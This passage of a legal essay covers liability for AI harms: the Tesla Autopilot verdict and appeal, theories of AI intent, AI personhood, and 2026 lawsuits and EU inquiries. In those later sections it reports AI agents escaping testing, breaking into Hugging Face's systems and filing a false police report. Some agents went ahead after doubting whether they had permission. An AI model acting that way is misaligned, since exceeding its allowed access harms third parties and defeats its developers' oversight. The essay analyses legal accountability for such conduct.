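McGee had already settled with the victims, so his column shows his share of the losses under the jury's percentages, not what he paid.

In Johnson and Verdicchio's terms, Tesla's management was the commissioning user, its engineers were the designers, and Autopilot was the artifact. McGee was only an end user, so the triad leaves him out, although the jury assigned him two-thirds of the fault. Johnson's 2006 version of the triad would include him.

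The jury assigned no share of liability to the software, although it was part of the cause. The software had detected the obstacles, but the car did not stop in time. The jury treated this failure as a question about Tesla's design and warnings, as the framework recommends.

Unlike Chockler and Halpern's scores, the percentages have to add up to 100, so each party gains by drawing attention to another's mistakes. Under Florida law, a defendant generally pays only its own share of the losses. Under the EU directive, however, a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because a third party, such as a driver, also contributed to the harm. If a European court had found the car defective and assessed the same losses, Tesla would have owed the victims all $129 million and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee.

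Most of what Tesla was ordered to pay was punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury found the driver primarily responsible, and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment. The first objection is weak, because a company can behave very badly and still contribute less to a crash than a driver who was not looking at the road. The second is more serious. Trial judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" the jury's findings.

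Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber argues that the verdict would expand the law by requiring carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would help Tesla only if the court calculated it from Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages. The punitive damages would then be a little under $130 million, and Tesla's total bill would fall to roughly $170 million. If the court used the victims' full losses instead, the limit would be about $387 million and the award would not change.

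### Whether the law should treat AI conduct as intentional

McGee and Tesla could both be liable even if no one meant to hurt anyone. Other rules, such as California's anti-hacking law, require a particular state of mind. If an AI system breaks into a computer and no human knew that it would, a court has to decide whether anyone broke in "knowingly".

Gervais and Nay think the law could sometimes treat an AI system's own conduct as intentional. They argue that legal intent has never depended only on what went on in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees knew. Gervais and Nay conclude that courts should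 ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of the rule they are applying.

Gervais and Nay would use existing rules about agents, employees and companies to attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable humans or firms. They treat the system's legal status as a separate question, so attributing its conduct this way would not make it a legal person.

To show that AI systems behave in ways courts already associate with purpose, researchers asked an agent to build a working web server despite obstacles such as missing software, permission errors and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal and almost never repeated a command that had failed. It succeeded most often when all the obstacles were present, apparently because this forced it to try a completely new approach. Courts infer purpose from similar behavior in people,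 since someone who keeps finding new ways to reach the same result probably didn't reach it by accident.

The experiment supports attributing the goal to whoever set it, because the researchers chose the goal. It is weaker evidence about cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where agents adopted an intermediate aim that nobody had given them.

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin write in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that AI programs resemble agents that have no intentions "but that create risks of harm to people" (quoted in Gervais and Nay). The law can deal with such agents by holding someone to an objective standard, usually reasonableness. If a self-driving car runs a stop sign, a court can ask whether a reasonable company would have put that car on the road, and make the company pay if not, without asking what the car was trying to do.

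Gervais and Nay differ from Ayres and Balkin mainly over whether the law should first trace harms to a human or ascribe intentions to AI. Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of denying that AI can have intentions and insisting on tracing everything to a human, but Ayres and Balkin also recognize that the law can *ascribe* intentions to entities that lack them.

In the case against OpenAI, the agents sometimes questioned in their written reasoning whether they had permission, and some went ahead anyway. Gervais and Nay's approach would let a court consider treating this as knowing access and attributing it to OpenAI. Under an objective standard, LASST could show that a reasonable company would have contained the agents better, but this would prove carelessness, not knowledge. Objective standards are simpler to apply, but they can't satisfy a statute that requires a guilty state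 of mind.

Neither approach makes the machine pay. Gervais and Nay's is more likely to be unfair to humans, because a company might be liable for deliberate hacking even if its employees were merely careless. This may be acceptable when a court orders the company to stop or to pay damages. Imprisoning an employee for what an AI system "knew" would be much harder to justify, and Gervais and Nay warn against turning criminal guilt into strict liability.

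Their approach could also help a careless developer. In negligence cases, someone else's deliberate wrongdoing can sometimes break the causal link between an earlier careless act and the harm. If courts began to call an AI system's conduct deliberate, a developer might argue that this conduct broke the link. California's ban on the autonomy defense should defeat the plainest version of that argument, but the statute still allows evidence about causation. In experiments, describing AI systems as agents led participants to hold the systems' makers less responsible, and jurors who divide fault might do the same.

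### Suing the AI itself

A more radical proposal would let victims bring claims against AI systems. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a flexible bundle of rights and responsibilities, which a society can take apart and assign as needed. For example, a society could make an AI system subject to sanctions without giving it the vote or assuming that it is conscious.

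Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their model. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so courts can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. In their hypothetical example, an AI system earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then harms someone, a court could seize its money or shut down its software.

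This departs from Johnson and Verdicchio's rule mainly in form. Selling a ship compensates the victims out of its owner's property, and nobody thinks the ship is guilty. Seizing an ownerless AI system's money would similarly repair some of the harm without settling whether its designers were negligent in building a system that could keep running after all supervision ended.

Owners who are alive and easy to find could use the same arrangement to protect themselves from liability. A company could give an AI system legal responsibility and very little money, then tell victims to sue the system. Gervais and Nay point out that several US states already allow AI systems to run limited liability companies without continuous human oversight. Personhood for AI would be safer if a claim against the system never replaced claims against the people behind it. Gervais and Nay think that attributing the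 system's conduct to those people serves the practical purpose of personhood anyway.

### Official action against OpenAI and Anthropic

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the developers' agents carried out cyberattacks and similar acts, including a false report to the Philadelphia police, "without human control".

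California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later and emphasized the company's decisions in his account of the Hugging Face break-in. In the complaint, as quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The nonprofits emphasize the machines' independence instead, but they also sue the developer.

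Bonta accuses OpenAI of public nuisance and unfair competition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. He seeks a court order, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If that is right, it matters most for the later incidents, because each earlier one made the next easier to foresee. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab faces. A company must still take care when others share the problem, although other labs' practices may help a court decide how much care was reasonable.

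The European Commission may also act. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents in which their agents entered other organizations' systems. Euronews reported that the Commission's AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month, though the decision might slip to January. As of December 6, the Commission would confirm only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

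The main legal obstacle is the EU AI Act's exemption for research and testing on models not yet on the market, since both companies' agents escaped during tests. But the Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks from developing them, as well as from selling or using them. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. If the Commission finds a violation on that basis, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales without having to prove that anyone there intended or expected the break-ins.
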